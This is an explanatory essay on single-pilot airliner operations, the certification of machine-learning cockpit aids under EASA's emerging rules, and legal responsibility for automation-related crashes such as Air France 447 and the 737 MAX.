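American accident data from the 1980s suggest that safety depends heavily on the second pilot when the first is incapacitated. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases of incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all with only one pilot aboard. The data may somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a solo pilot who fell ill but still landed might never have entered an accident database.

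The second pilot is also built into the medical standard for airline pilots. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may have up to about a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year. The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the risk is about one in a million per hour.
2. Only about a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a collapse is immediately dangerous, which leaves one in 10 million.
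3. The other pilot fails to take over in no more than one of 100 such cases, which brings the risk of a crash down to one in a billion, the limit for catastrophic failures.

With only one pilot, the third step disappears. An automatic system would have to take over successfully at least 99% of the time near the ground. It would also have to land the aircraft if the pilot collapsed in cruise, as a second pilot would. Across all phases of flight, the system could fail in only about one case in 1,000. Garmin's Autoland has made one emergency landing so far, in a small turboprop whose pilots were conscious.

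An airliner with such a system could more or less fly itself. Bainbridge warned about the job this would leave its one pilot, who would mostly watch but sometimes have to make difficult decisions at short notice. ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021) reports that Thomas Edwards of NASA asked whether one pilot was "a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots". If the aircraft can cope when its pilot is unconscious, an airline would have to explain why it still needs one. The best answer is probably that a pilot can use judgement in situations the designers did not foresee.

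Some designs put the second pilot on the ground. Giving every flight its own ground pilot wouldn't save any salaries, so one person would have to monitor several flights and step in when needed. That person would face the same boredom and sudden workload as the pilot in the air, and would depend on a radio link that must be reliable and secure against attackers.

### Who wants what

Airbus has described eMCO as an ambition for long-haul flights. It would profit from selling an aircraft that airlines could operate with fewer pilots, and it knows more than anyone else about the systems that would make this possible. Outsiders cannot check its case until it publishes evidence about those systems. According to *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023), most major aircraft manufacturers and suppliers of cockpit electronics are working on single-pilot aircraft.

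The pilots' unions oppose both arrangements. ALPA, the Air Line Pilots Association, argues that a smaller crew means more work for the remaining pilot, removes a layer of monitoring and leaves one person to handle emergencies that need two. The NASA results support the first two points but only partly support the third, since the lone pilots all landed. ALPA also represents people whose jobs would be at risk, and the title of its 2024 white paper, *A Gamble with Safety*, suggests that a better cockpit would be unlikely to change its position. But its members would be aboard the aircraft, so they also have a personal interest in its safety.

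The FAA still requires at least two pilots on every airliner. It took part in the NASA experiment, and its decision on the Citations moved towards larger crews. If the FAA or EASA relaxed a rule and an accident happened under it, the agency would share the blame, while the savings would go to airlines and manufacturers. That gives both agencies a reason to be cautious even if the evidence improves.

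EASA has changed its position the most since manufacturers first approached it. It had begun work on rules that would permit eMCO, but after the 2025 study it shifted its rulemaking to advanced cockpit technology for crews of two. The new systems would reduce workload and monitor pilots for drowsiness and incapacitation. EASA would consider a smaller crew only after the systems had proved useful on normal flights. It also wants a solution to security threats, a serious concern after a first officer alone in the cockpit crashed Germanwings 9525.

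Airlines could learn a good deal from these trials without giving up the second pilot. If a camera failed to detect that one pilot was drowsy, the other might notice, and researchers could count the misses and false alarms. Researchers would learn much less about how pilots behave after two hours alone, because the second pilot would still be there.

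## What changes when the software has learned from data?

Flight computers on today's airliners follow rules that engineers wrote. A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, and nobody may be able to put those rules into words. This makes it harder for engineers to prove that the software is safe and for pilots to predict what it will do. Several proposed cockpit aids, such as cameras that detect drowsiness and software that follows radio calls, would probably use machine learning.

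### Written rules and trained models

To build conventional software that warns a crew when the aircraft is not lined up with the runway, engineers write a requirement, for example that an alert must sound if the aircraft stays too far from the runway's radio beam for two seconds. Programmers then turn the requirement into code. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, developers must connect everything the software does to a documented requirement and show by testing that it meets each one. They also test the software with failed equipment and invalid data.

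A trained version could use a camera instead. Engineers collect images of runways and mark where the runway is in each one. An algorithm runs the images through a model with a very large set of adjustable numbers and measures how far the model's answers are from the marked positions. It then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. This is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the numbers according to rewards and penalties for the results.

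Engineers can read every number in the finished model, but no group of numbers corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway at dusk". Once they stop training the model, the same image will normally produce the same answer, but they cannot easily predict its answer to an image they have not tried.

Conventional software surprises people too. The Asiana 214 crew did not know that, in HOLD mode, the 777's autothrottle would not add thrust if the aircraft flew too slowly. But Boeing had designed that behaviour, and a better manual would have explained it. If a trained model has a similar exception, its engineers may not know about it, and so cannot put it in the manual.

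Learned software is also repaired differently. After Qantas 72, Airbus could find and rewrite the rule that had let the false data through. Engineers usually correct a trained model by adding examples and training it again, which can also change its output for images it used to get right. They then have to repeat much of the testing.

### What certification can still check

The safety of systems that learn "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", according to the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning. EASA proposed a substitute called learning assurance in a concept paper of March 2024. Regulators would examine the data and the training as well as the finished software. In outline, a manufacturer would have to:

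1. Define the conditions the model must handle, such as the types of runway, the weather and the light.
2. Collect data that represent those conditions, and check the labels.
3. Train the model on some of the data and test it on data that played no part in the training.
4. Install the frozen model in the aircraft's equipment and test it again.
5. Monitor it in service for declining performance or conditions outside the defined range.

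The second step is probably the hardest. Suppose a model fails to detect the runway in 10% of approaches into low sun and in 0.01% of all others. If the test images include no low sun, engineers will measure a failure rate of one in 10,000. If 1% of real approaches are into low sun, the true rate will be about 11 times as high.

A large number of images can also be falsely reassuring. A camera that records 30 frames a second for two minutes produces 3,600 images, but they all show one runway in one kind of weather, so for most purposes they count as one test.

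In its June 2026 draft, EASA wants manufacturers to limit uncertainty and be able to manage it, but does not expect anyone to check every possible behaviour, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. Defined operating conditions partly replace the link between code and requirements. A monitor can check whether the aircraft is within those conditions, but the model may still be wrong there.

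EASA therefore also limits how much harm a model's failure may do. Aviation software has an assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D). Under the 2024 paper, EASA would at first accept models trained on labelled data only at levels C and D, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It would not accept models that keep learning in service.

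A manufacturer could bring a trained model under this limit by assuming that the crew will catch its mistakes. Boeing made this kind of assumption about MCAS and was wrong. The assumption needs stronger evidence for a trained model, because nobody can give pilots a full list of the situations where the model might make a mistake.

### Who decides at each level

EASA sorts systems that contain a trained model into three main levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the system runs with little or no human involvement. The classification starts from the four stages of a task that Parasuraman and colleagues described.

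| Level | What the system does | Example | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the pilot's information | Highlights nearby traffic on a camera image | The pilot decides everything |
| 1B | Supports a choice | Suggests the radio frequency a controller has just given | The pilot accepts or changes it |
| 2A | Decides or acts under the pilot's direction | Continues an automatic landing at the decision height, or breaks it off | The pilot can check every decision and override it |
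| 2B | Shares goals with the pilot and divides the tasks as the flight goes on | A virtual co-pilot handles the radio while the pilot flies by hand | Shared, but the pilot can intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person overseeing it | An airliner flies itself and alerts a supervisor on the ground | The supervisor can override it when safety requires |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | An airliner lands itself after its only pilot collapses | Nobody can override it |

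The two airliner examples at level 3 are hypothetical. EASA illustrates 3A with a person supervising a fleet of drones. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September adds a level 0, for software that analyses information in the background without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

Software with a high AI level does not necessarily have more power over the pilot than conventional software. In normal law, an Airbus's flight control software can block a captain's command to pitch up further, but it has no AI level because engineers wrote its limits by hand.

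The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects to giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, and argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers. Conventional flight computers already have some authority, so the objection is convincing only if trained models deserve less trust than written rules. The association says that a trained model may stop answering at the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or make up an answer without warning the user. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their decisions.

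Level 2B also gives a pilot more chances to rely on the software for a task it is no longer doing, because the division of tasks can change during the flight. In EASA's example, the pilot and the software descend the aircraft together. The software controls the speed, while the pilot controls pitch and trim and leaves the throttles alone. The pilot flying Asiana 214 believed he had much the same arrangement. EASA's rule that only one partner may have a task at any time helps only if the pilot knows which partner has it.

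### A computer that taxis the aircraft

The 2024 paper describes an experimental system that EASA studied with Boeing. After the aircraft lands at Seattle-Tacoma, the software monitors the radio for the aircraft's call sign, interprets the controller's taxi instructions and reads them back. It uses sensors to locate the aircraft and any obstacles, then plans a route. The crew checks the route on a display and switches the system on. The software steers, brakes and controls the thrust until the aircraft reaches the gate, stopping before each runway or holding point unless the aircraft has clearance to continue. The pilots can take over at any time.

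The expected benefits are less work for the crew and better awareness of the surroundings. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an account of an automatic system that stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway without pilot input. One stop shows that this is possible, but not how often such a system would miss an object or brake hard for a shadow. Pilots would also be monitoring instead of steering, so their thoughts would be more likely to wander.

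The system is awkward to classify. The software reads instructions back to the controller without asking a pilot first, which gives it a little authority of its own and points to level 2B. EASA's general rule is to choose the higher level when in doubt, but the worked example classifies the system as 2A because it fits that level in every other respect. The readback is a modest risk, because a controller who hears a mistake can correct it. But the level helps determine how much evidence a manufacturer must produce, so manufacturers will have a reason to argue for the lower one.

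### Virtual co-pilots and decision aids

EASA found no convincing example of level 2B outside research, so it invented one, a co-pilot called Proxima for an airliner with a single human pilot. In the scenario, the autopilot fails during a descent into Frankfurt and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima takes over the radio, enters data in the flight management system and manages faults, and it can lower the landing gear. It talks with the pilot in ordinary language. Cameras and sensors would track the pilot's gaze, blinking, grip and sweat to estimate workload and detect incapacitation.

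Proxima describes what designers might aim for, and nobody has flown with it. Software can already hold a conversation, but noticing that a pilot has stopped coping looks much harder. Zon and Roelen found no sensor that could reliably replace a colleague in doing this.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built and tested Air-Guardian (2023), a system that tracks the pilot's attention. It uses an eye tracker to record where the pilot is looking and calculates which parts of the camera image have most influenced its own neural network. Mobility Engineering's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* (2024) describes the idea as two pilots, one human and one computer, who both have their hands on the controls. The human steers while both are focused on the same things, and the computer takes over if the human misses something.

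The researchers tested Air-Guardian in simulated flights with a fixed-wing aircraft and on a small four-rotor drone, and reported that it was particularly effective when too much information had distracted the pilot. Where they had no eye-tracking data, they used a second network trained to imitate a pilot, so some of the evidence doesn't involve a person. A mismatch in attention also doesn't show whether the pilot or the network is right. The network may never have learned to recognise an aircraft that the pilot can see is on a collision course, and an automatic takeover would then give control to the system that had missed the danger. A warning would be safer in that case, but it would help less if the pilot was too overloaded to respond.

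FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, organises information, compares options and points out what is uncertain, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). It does not operate the controls. Its name comes from a method that crews use for difficult decisions: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The company says that the pilot still decides and can trace the software's reasoning.

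Such an aid could show a crew with failed hydraulics the stopping distances at both airports and mark the low reading in the second system as unexplained. It might also have helped the A350 crews who missed the notice that Lisbon had closed. FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at an EASA conference in September 2026. Attendees voted for the winners, so the competition did not test whether crews choose better airports with the aid. A useful test would give crews the same diversions with and without the aid, and make the aid wrong in some of them.

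### Which rules exist so far

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for levels 1 and 2, covering how developers assure the software, how people work with it, and ethics. They also respond to the European Union's AI Act, under which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Rules for reinforcement learning and generative AI would come later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

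On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third version of its concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from stored facts and rules) and level 3 (EASA, 2026). According to mefby, level 3 systems could have a remote supervisor who steps in after an alert, or they could be supervised by a separate computer system. The second arrangement would satisfy a demand for oversight without any person taking part in the flight. It could work only if the supervising system did not make the same mistakes as the one it supervised.

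None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposed rules closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The concept paper, on which comments closed on 12 August, is guidance on what EASA may later require.

Forecasts of when these systems will fly differ widely. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reported that EASA planned for human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The head of training at a flying school told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035. Level 1 approval is much closer. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would make a first approval possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level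 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warning software as a likely early use, followed by traffic detection.

The FAA has set no dates. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) accepts that systems that learn their abilities present a new challenge. According to Autonomy Global, the agency prefers to work through individual uses and build general rules from them. This lets the FAA learn from simple cases first, but gives manufacturers less idea of what it will eventually require. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, found that it was still uncertain how to certify trained models for tasks such as collision avoidance.

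Speech recognition now usually relies on trained models. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's draft guidance gives manual controls precedence over spoken commands. In one example, a system recognises 93% of words but carries out only 65% of commands. The gap could arise because a command usually contains several words. If a system has a 93% chance of getting each word right, it will get all the words in a six-word command right about 65% of the time. A manufacturer that advertised the 93% figure would make crews far too confident in the system.

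### Would crews catch more mistakes, or fewer?

A trained model could help catch more errors if it fails in different circumstances from existing systems. For example, spoofed satellite signals can cause errors in the navigation system and the terrain warning system at the same time. A model that recognises runways in camera images would not depend on those signals. Conditions such as fog and glare could make it fail, but they are unrelated to spoofing. A model that used the same satellite position as the existing systems would add much less protection, however well it was trained.

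A learned model can catch the crew's mistakes, but the crew also has to catch the model's. In an invented example, crews make 100 dangerous errors in a million flights, and existing warnings catch 90 of them. A new model catches eight of the remaining ten but makes 20 dangerous errors of its own. If the crew catches none of those, 22 dangerous errors go uncaught instead of ten.

| Share of the model's failures that the crew catches | Crew errors still uncaught | Model failures uncaught | Total |
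|---|---|---|---|
| No model fitted | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The model makes flying safer only if crews catch more than 60% of its failures. Designers can reduce the risk by letting the model warn but not act, because a false warning is usually less dangerous than a wrong control movement. This follows the 1951 Fitts report's advice that people should do the work and machines should check it.

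Frequent false alarms do damage because they give crews good reason to doubt every alarm, including the true ones. Suppose that one approach in 100,000 is heading for the wrong runway, and that a model detects 99% of these but also gives a false alarm on one approach in 1,000. In a million approaches, crews will hear about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

Conventional warning systems also give false alarms, but crews can often learn when to expect them. They can read in a manual, for example, that spoofing sets off terrain warnings over open sea. A trained model's false alarms may follow no known pattern. EASA wants such systems to give pilots explanations that are reliable, relevant and well timed. If a message said that glare was hiding the runway, the crew would know to look for themselves. But an explanation can sound plausible without giving the real cause of the model's answer.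 The results that Berger and colleagues re-examined suggest that crews would also need simulator practice with feedback on when the model was wrong.

Under EASA's 2026 draft, mefby writes, the agency could lower the required assurance level by one step if a manufacturer can show that its model makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The manufacturer would have to measure both the crew errors that the model catches and the new failures it introduces.

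The draft also provides for "shadow operations", in which a model runs on real flights without influencing them. Engineers could count how often it would have given a false alarm and how often it would have caught an error the crew missed. They would learn nothing about how often crews catch the model's mistakes, because no pilot would be relying on it.

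## Who answers when the pilot and the computer fail together?

The captain answers first, because aviation law makes one pilot responsible for the whole flight, however much of it the computers fly. Courts can also hold the airline and the manufacturer liable, and in May 2026 a French appeal court convicted both over the crash of Air France Flight 447. A flight computer can't be punished, so when the automation does something wrong, the dispute is over which people and companies should answer for it.

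### Three meanings of responsibility

Being responsible for a task can mean doing it, having authority over it, or being answerable for the result. When a captain lets the first officer land the aircraft, the first officer does the task, but the captain keeps the authority and is still answerable. Automation can separate these three kinds of responsibility further.

| Task | Who does it | Who has authority over it |
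|---|---|---|
| Holding altitude in cruise | The autopilot | The pilots, who can change the target or switch the autopilot off |
| Keeping an Airbus in normal law from stalling during a hard pull | The flight control computers | The computers |
| Climbing or descending to avoid another aircraft | Usually the pilot flying | The collision avoidance system, unless obeying it would endanger the aircraft |
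| Trimming a 737 MAX nose-down at a high angle of attack | MCAS | The pilots, who could switch off the electric trim |

The captain is answerable for the operation of the aircraft in all four cases. Computers have taken over most of the steering and navigation in the past century, but they have gained authority over only a few things, and the law still holds none of them answerable. Pilots can also have authority but little practical ability to use it, like the Lion Air pilots, who did not know that MCAS existed.

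### The captain's legal position

US regulations make the pilot in command, the legal term for the captain, "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) notes that this wording has stayed the same for decades and that courts have consistently used it to decide who is liable. The international standard, in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", and neither rule makes an exception for when the autopilot is flying.

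Others besides the captain have duties. A manufacturer has to show that its design is safe and tell airlines about dangerous faults. An airline has to train its crews and maintain its aircraft. The regulator checks both and can order changes.

Manufacturers, airlines and pilots rely on one another. For example, Airbus's safety classification for a loss of airspeed readings depended on training that airlines had to supply. When that training proved inadequate, the pilots had to cope with the result.

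Answering for an accident can mean losing a licence, paying compensation or facing a criminal charge. The airline is usually the first to pay compensation. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, it must pay passengers' families up to a set amount even if it did nothing wrong. Criminal cases are rarer and depend much more on who was at fault.

### Air France and Airbus on trial

The pilots of Flight 447 had died, so French prosecutors could pursue only the companies for involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways, magistrates dismissed the case in 2019 for lack of evidence. The families appealed successfully and the case went to trial, where the prosecutors themselves called a conviction "impossible".

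In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. The judges found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash, Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. They also found several civil faults, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*. Civil faults can support a compensation claim without a criminal conviction.

The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but then appealed against it. After an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each of the 228 people who died. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* puts the fine at a few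 minutes of either company's revenue.

The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. In the passages quoted in Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, the appeal judges reasoned that a company can be guilty even if its fault was only one of several causes. They also considered the faults together, because their accumulation had created the situation in which the crash could happen.

An invented example shows how much this can change the outcome. Suppose that better information about the probes would have given the flight a 50% chance of survival, and better training a 60% chance. Neither failing certainly caused the crash. But if the two chances are independent, correcting both failings would have given the flight an 80% chance. The failings therefore look more like a cause when a court considers them together.

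The appeal judges found that Airbus had underestimated how serious a failure of the speed probes could be and had not properly informed the airlines that used them. By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 cases of probes icing up at high altitude. Airbus was convicted even though EASA had accepted its classification of the failure.

The court faulted Air France for not training its pilots to handle several failures at once, and for paying too little attention to crews who had reported similar incidents.

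Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports that the judges did not rule out pilot errors but considered the crew insufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure". The presiding judge went further, saying that nothing could be held against the pilots. The Standard quotes the court as finding Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible".

That judgement is about blame, so it is compatible with the BEA's finding that the pilot flying pulled the aircraft into a stall. A person can cause an accident without being at fault if others left them unprepared for it. Still, "solely" is hard to reconcile with the 13 earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings and flew on safely, apparently without using the procedure. So poor preparation probably does not fully explain why the pilot kept pulling for so long.

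Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. The court reviews points of law, not facts, so it could reject the appeal judges' approach to causation without making new findings about what happened in the cockpit.

A second French case against an airline followed within months. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 crash of a flight from Ouagadougou to Algiers, which killed all 116 people on board. Investigators had concluded that ice probably blocked pressure sensors in the engines, causing the autothrottle to supply too little thrust, and that the crew reacted too late as the aircraft slowed and stalled.

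### The criminal case against Boeing

US prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the regulator, not with killing anyone. According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The employees had dealt with the part of the FAA that decides how much training pilots need for a new model, so the deception affected what airlines taught their crews.

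Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met conditions that included a programme to prevent further fraud. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only individual they charged, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner.

The families objected that prosecutors had made the deal without consulting them. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor held that the conspiracy had directly harmed relatives of the people who died, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. This was the closest the criminal case came to finding that Boeing's conduct caused the crashes. O'Connor later called the case "the deadliest corporate crime in our nation's history", as the families' lawyer recalls in Reason, but concluded he had no power to change the deal.

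In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Department of Justice said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because of how the two sides would choose an independent monitor.

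In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes him as saying the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

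The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It found that prosecutors had consulted them properly about the second deal and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can revive the charge only if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

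Payments to the families from a $444.5 million fund were due to begin by September, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The fund, which is in addition to an earlier one of $500 million, comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people who died if divided equally.

Boeing has therefore paid far more than Airbus or Air France, but no criminal court has convicted it or ruled on the design of MCAS. The case also did not decide whether the pilots made mistakes. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS, but only as background. That description leaves out the software's design, and it fits the Ethiopian crew poorly because the FAA had issued its warning before their crash.

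Civil cases have not settled the question. A Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight. Her mother says in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme* that Boeing had accepted liability, so the trial dealt only with the amount of compensation and did not examine who in the company made which decisions.

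### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Elish argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an accident for the failure of a system they barely controlled. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Part of her argument is that FAA guidance treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot appears to have failed.

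Elish uses Flight 447 as one of her main examples. The BEA's report gave several causes, including the displays and the training, but American headlines focused on the pilots' loss of control. Elish contrasts this with a 1986 article that said the A320's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Pilots got most of the blame when the automation stopped working, though they had received little credit while it worked.

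Airbus and Air France also blamed pilot error throughout the French case, which fits Elish's argument. The outcome does not fit it, because the appeal court put all the legal blame on the companies. The main French pilots' union, which had joined the case to argue that the accident was not the pilots' fault alone, called the ruling an essential step. But the ruling came 17 years after the crash, and Elish expects human operators to be blamed mostly in the immediate aftermath. She was also writing about public opinion, especially in America, rather than legal liability.

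Elish's description of the pilots' control is less convincing, because the crew lacked preparation more than control. The A330 responded to the stick after the autopilot disconnected, and she accepts that the crew had enough information to react.

The MAX pilots fit the description better because the software kept undoing their corrections, but most of the lasting blame has gone to Boeing. Elish allows for exceptions like this when a product has an egregious defect. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known, and the press blamed the computer.

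The exception makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain blame falling on either the operator or the manufacturer. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often the pattern occurs. A better test would take a large set of accidents, have independent experts estimate how much control each crew had, and compare those estimates with the blame assigned in early news reports and later court rulings.

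### The case for one commander

Making one person answerable can make flights safer, even if captains sometimes take too much blame. In an emergency, someone has to choose quickly between imperfect options, as the captain of US Airways 1549 did when he chose to land in the river. A captain who must answer for the flight also has a strong reason to refuse an aircraft or fuel load that seems unsafe. And uncertainty about who is in charge can be dangerous, as it may have been on Flight 447 after the captain went to rest.

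*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international pilots' federations (ECA and IFALPA), argues that a human should always have the final authority. It warns that if pilots share decisions with an AI system and liability is unclear, they may choose what protects them legally over what is safest. For example, a pilot might follow a computer's poor advice to divert because nobody would blame a pilot for obeying it.

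That risk is plausible, but the associations offer no experiment or accident data to support it, and they represent people whose authority is at stake. Having one commander can also cause delay, as when some first officers in the A350 simulator study waited for the absent captain to choose an airport.

The associations agree with Elish that, as long as pilots remain accountable for decisions made with AI, they should have matching control over the system and understanding of it. A captain can be in command and have to explain every decision afterwards without being blamed for a fault that only the manufacturer could have found.

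### What aviation professionals told EASA

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports how 231 aviation professionals responded to an EASA survey about eight imagined uses of AI, which closed in January 2024. About three-quarters of them worked directly with AI, and EASA recruited them through its own AI community and online, so they do not represent pilots in general.

In one scenario, an AI system breaks off a landing by itself when it predicts that the approach will become unsafe, though the pilot can override it. Half of respondents would accept this, 34% would not, and the rest had no opinion. Those who objected were most often concerned about keeping human oversight of the system, followed by accountability. One asked whether the crew would be exempt from blame for the system's errors.

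The survey used an air traffic control scenario to study who people think should answer for a failure. A digital controller gives instructions to aircraft, while a human colleague coordinates traffic in and out of the area. The digital controller lets two aircraft get too close, without further consequences. Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
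|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control organisation | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the digital controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Its manufacturer | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Regulator | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Human controller | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Berlenga concludes that respondents put most responsibility on the organisation that uses the system. But the survey listed the designer and the manufacturer separately, and together they got 37.6% of the answers on responsibility, slightly more than the organisation did. It is clearer that respondents put little responsibility on the human controller, though this may not apply to a captain, who has legal authority over the whole flight. In the survey's scenario, the digital controller detected and resolved the conflicts by itself.

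Some respondents still expected to take the blame. One wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". Of the 231 respondents, 227 wanted rules on accountability for highly automated systems.

Rules for assigning responsibility would have to account for how much control the right to override gives a pilot. If the AI system breaks off a landing just above the runway and the pilot has two seconds to override it, the pilot formally has authority over the decision but almost no time to use it. It would be fairer for the manufacturer to answer for a bad decision in that case. If the system instead gives its advice five miles from the runway and explains why, the pilot has time to judge it and can reasonably answer for the choice.
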